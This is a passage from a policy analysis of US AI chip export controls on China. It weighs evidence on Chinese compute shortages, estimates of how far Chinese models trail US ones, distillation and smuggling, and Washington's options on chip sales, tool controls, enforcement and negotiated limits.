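Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, so Amodei, like Huang, has money at stake. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that controls on chipmaking tools were crucial to keeping the American lead.

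Supporters argue that Beijing would have pursued self-reliance anyway, so the US gave up less by imposing the controls than critics think. They also point to the controls on chipmaking tools, which have left China without the best lithography machines and short of high-bandwidth memory. Without those controls, Huawei's guaranteed customers would probably get more and better chips. The two kinds of control work best together, because a ban on chip exports raises demand for Chinese chips and limits on tools keep Chinese factories from meeting that demand.

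The best evidence for this side comes from Chinese companies. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because the company had used less computing power to train it.

A month later, several of China's leading AI researchers spoke at a summit that Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted in Beijing (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said his team was "stretched thin." He put the odds of any Chinese company leapfrogging OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%, according to Business Today's *Alibaba's Qwen chief explains why US export controls give America edge* (2026). Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, warned that the gap might be widening. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports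 that speakers described American computing infrastructure as 10 to 100 times larger than China's, leaving Chinese companies to concentrate on current projects.

The shortage has since affected customers:

- In July 2026, Moonshot suspended new subscriptions to Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing power, according to Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*.
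- On 15 November, users of DeepSeek's website and app began running into limits on chats. Caixin reported two days later that Chinese developers were releasing new models more slowly and looking to other products for growth.
- After Washington restricted overseas rentals, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, called the rule "unfortunate" and said the company's next model would take longer to train, according to Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*.
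- Alibaba's chief executive said the growth of its AI cloud business might slow from 53% to between 30% and 45% until its own chips ship, and that the company might shrink a 20-gigawatt expansion plan, according to *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026).

A shortage doesn't by itself prove that the controls work. American AI companies also limit heavy users, and Beijing is holding back H200s that would ease the shortage. Executives may also blame chips for slow progress that has other causes. Lau's statement is the best evidence of the four because he tied a specific delay to a specific US rule, although the delay hasn't happened yet.

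Critics respond that Chinese companies learn to use chips more efficiently when they are scarce. Kendra Schaefer argues in DigiChina's collection that a leaner, better-coordinated network will help China over the long term, however the controls turn out. But Amodei had argued in January 2025 that when training becomes cheaper, developers spend the savings on training smarter models, so efficiency doesn't reduce their need for chips. American companies can also copy the methods that Chinese developers publish and apply them with far more computing power.

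### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most recent estimates of the gap between Chinese and American AI compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so these estimates roughly compare the two countries. Researchers usually take a Chinese model's score and check how long ago an American model first reached it.

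*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap with an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Three other sources found longer gaps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 in April and found it eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave a personal estimate in *On Kimi K3* in July. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models could complete.

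| Comparison | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 and leading US models (CAISI) | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Kimi K3 and leading closed models (Mowshowitz) | July 2026 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Open-weight and closed models (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The estimates in the table use different tests and models, so their order doesn't show that the gap shrank steadily. Raschka's own figures do show a decline for major Chinese releases. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's figure had grown to 93 because a month had passed. The UK's AI Security Institute also found a smaller gap for open models, four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The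 Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Other measures show no clear trend. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extrapolated the gap on a popular index and projected that it would reach zero on that date. Dborin doubted the result because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on a related index.

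The American lead over China on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, shrank mostly before 2025. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a study by the Washington think tank SCSP, reports that the lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then rose to 9 by November 2025. It was 5 points when Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 were the two countries' leading models.

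Percentages are less useful because they don't show how long the weaker model's developer will need to catch up. If one model scores 80 on a test and another scores 75, the gap is 6% whether catching up takes a month or a year. Percentage gaps also shrink when both models approach the maximum score. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between the US and China at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks for all years, because each benchmark reflects what mattered when researchers wrote it.

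The gap also depends on the task. Kimi K3 beat the best American models in a test of designing web pages and other user interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed well below the leading models in government cybersecurity tests. Most of these comparisons also leave out unreleased models, where American laboratories probably have the larger lead.

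### Why doesn't the compute gap produce a bigger model gap?

Chinese models are closer to American ones than the difference in computing power would suggest. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If computing power were all that mattered, a developer with a tenth as much as its rivals would trail them by 17 to 20 months. Including the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad reduces the American lead from about 10:1 to 7:1, and the expected lag to 15 to 17 months. The measured lag is far shorter. (National totals are only a rough guide, because a country can concentrate its chips on a few developers.)

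Efficiency explains some of the difference. DeepSeek and Moonshot have found ways to train and run good models with less computation, and a company that follows others needs less compute because it already knows which methods work.

Distillation explains another part. A developer trains its model to imitate answers collected from a strong model, which takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. SCSP reports that Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of collecting at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Operators linked to Alibaba allegedly collected more than 28 million of those exchanges. These are one company's accusations, and SCSP notes that benchmark scores can't distinguish gains due to distillation from Chinese developers' own advances.

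Smuggled and rented American chips also help explain why the gap between Chinese and American models is small. Chinese developers may have trained some of their best models on chips that Washington wanted to withhold. If so, the small gap shows that developers can get around the controls, not that a lack of chips wouldn't hold them back. Critics can fairly answer that Washington should judge the controls by how well they work in practice, including any evasion.

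In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese progress into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States, including through distillation and smuggled chips. The distinction matters for policy because, if American progress slowed, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would depend more on their own chips, data and researchers.

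The model gap is therefore a poor test of the controls. The controls more visibly limit how many people Chinese companies can serve and how many experiments they can run. Moonshot had one of the world's best models in July but had to turn away customers. An AI system that few people can use does less work for the economy and the military. Limited capacity may also slow the development of later models, since developers increasingly use AI to do AI research.

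### What leverage does a domestic network leave?

If Chinese suppliers provide at least 80% of the plan's chips, a complete US ban on chip sales would affect at most a fifth of those chips, and possibly none. A US threat to stop selling would therefore put less pressure on Beijing than it did in 2022.

US leverage would then depend more on the supplies that Chinese chipmakers still need. Tools are the most durable source of leverage, because new factories need machines and existing ones need parts and engineers. Memory is the most urgent need, since Huawei is using up its foreign stock and CXMT needs imported tools to expand. Both sources of leverage shrink as Chinese toolmakers improve. The plan's large purchases of domestic chips would also give chipmakers more reason to invest in domestic tools.

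Remote access gives Washington leverage mainly over AI developers such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which want Blackwell chips for their best models. The plan's operators, such as China Mobile and China Telecom, don't need Malaysian data centers to serve Chinese government offices. The November rule on overseas rentals therefore affects leading developers first and the operators very little, unless developers move their work to the plan's network.

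The United States would also learn less about Chinese computing. Huawei's sales inside China don't involve the customer checks and laboratory tests that H200 exports require. Exporters had to apply for licenses, which is partly why Congress could report exactly how many chips BIS had approved. Estimates of Huawei's 2026 production, by contrast, differ by a factor of almost two.

This loss is real but limited. BIS had little ability to verify what happened to licensed chips inside China, and Beijing let in so few that the reports would have covered only a small part of the country's computing power. Researchers can still estimate the rest from satellite images, tenders and company accounts, though with much wider margins of error.

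### What could Washington do next?

| Option | China's computing power through 2028 | After 2028 | US leverage and information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell older chips | Higher | Lower only if sales slow Chinese chipmakers | Customer checks, but Beijing can refuse to buy |
| Tighten tool controls with allies | Somewhat lower | Much lower, unless Chinese tools catch up | Stronger for as long as China needs foreign tools |
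| Improve enforcement | Much lower | Lower, but by less as Chinese output grows | Better counts of chips outside China |
| Bargain over limits | Depends on the deal | Depends on the deal | Requires a way to check Chinese-made chips |

**Selling older chips** can slow Huawei only if customers buy American chips instead of Chinese ones. At present they would mostly buy both, because Chinese factories can't fill their orders. The 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong would add about 20% to the computing power China is likely to have at the end of 2026, and Huawei would probably still sell every chip it made.

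American chip sales would displace more Chinese chips if China had a surplus, which one Bernstein analyst expects for inference chips by 2028. But Beijing would then have even less reason to admit American chips. The main benefits of selling now are revenue for Nvidia, the US government's 25% share and some continued use of CUDA. Congress is considering the AI Overwatch Act, which would write the restrictions on sales of the newer Blackwell chips into law for at least 18 months, according to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

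**Tightening tool controls** would do the most to limit the plan in its later years, because Beijing is counting on more domestic memory by then. A ban on servicing could take effect within months. Huang's objection to chip controls applies here too, since tool controls give Chinese toolmakers guaranteed customers. The objection is weaker for lithography, where Chinese toolmakers are furthest behind, than for etching and cleaning. The MATCH Act would tighten tool controls, but it depends on the Netherlands and Japan cooperating, or on Washington being willing to pressure them.

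**Improving enforcement** would reduce China's computing power soonest, since smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of it. By the same rough arithmetic, halving a developer's computing power would add five or six months to its lag. Investigators could detect some smuggling with simple checks. Grunewald points out that a Bangkok firm in the Supermicro smuggling case reportedly received servers that would need more than 100 megawatts, when all of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of data center capacity.

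McGuire describes similar warning signs at Megaspeed. It became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership moved to a new Singapore company and three weeks after Washington tightened the rules on Chinese-owned buyers. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet it later bought billions of dollars of chips. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on a "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. McGuire suspects one of them was Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Chinese-owned firms can still legally buy AI chips inside the United States.

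Sellers are responsible for much of the screening. Lawmakers from both parties questioned Nvidia's top lawyer on 2 December and said afterward that nobody at the company had really been in charge of export compliance (*Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say*, 2026). At a Senate hearing the next day, Senator Tim Scott questioned whether such companies could be trusted without "perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). McGuire wants investigators to establish how many chips went to which data centers. BIS would need that information to enforce its new rule.

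Critics of tighter enforcement note that much of this trade was legal. *Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (Parekh, 2026) argues that two administrations chose to leave the rental route open, and that this kept foreign data centers on American technology. Nvidia had also asked its cloud partners outside China to keep Chinese customers below a limit that ranged from 30% to 49%. If licenses are slow or unpredictable, some Southeast Asian operators may turn to Huawei, although it has few chips to spare.

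**Bargaining over limits** could mean an ordinary trade deal or an agreement to restrain AI itself. Beijing's import policy shows that H200s are worth little to it in a trade deal. Chipmaking tools and memory are worth much more, but offering them would weaken the controls that matter most after 2028. American negotiators may also disagree among themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick reportedly differ over chip exports (China Money Network, *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny*, 2026).

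An agreement to limit AI computing would require each country to know roughly how many chips the other has. A Chinese network built from domestic chips would make China's chips harder to count because there would be no export records to check. Beijing could supply some of the figures, since its monitoring platform already covers about two-thirds of the country's AI capacity. The United States would still need inspections or some other way to find chips outside the platform, and it would have to offer China similar access to American data centers.
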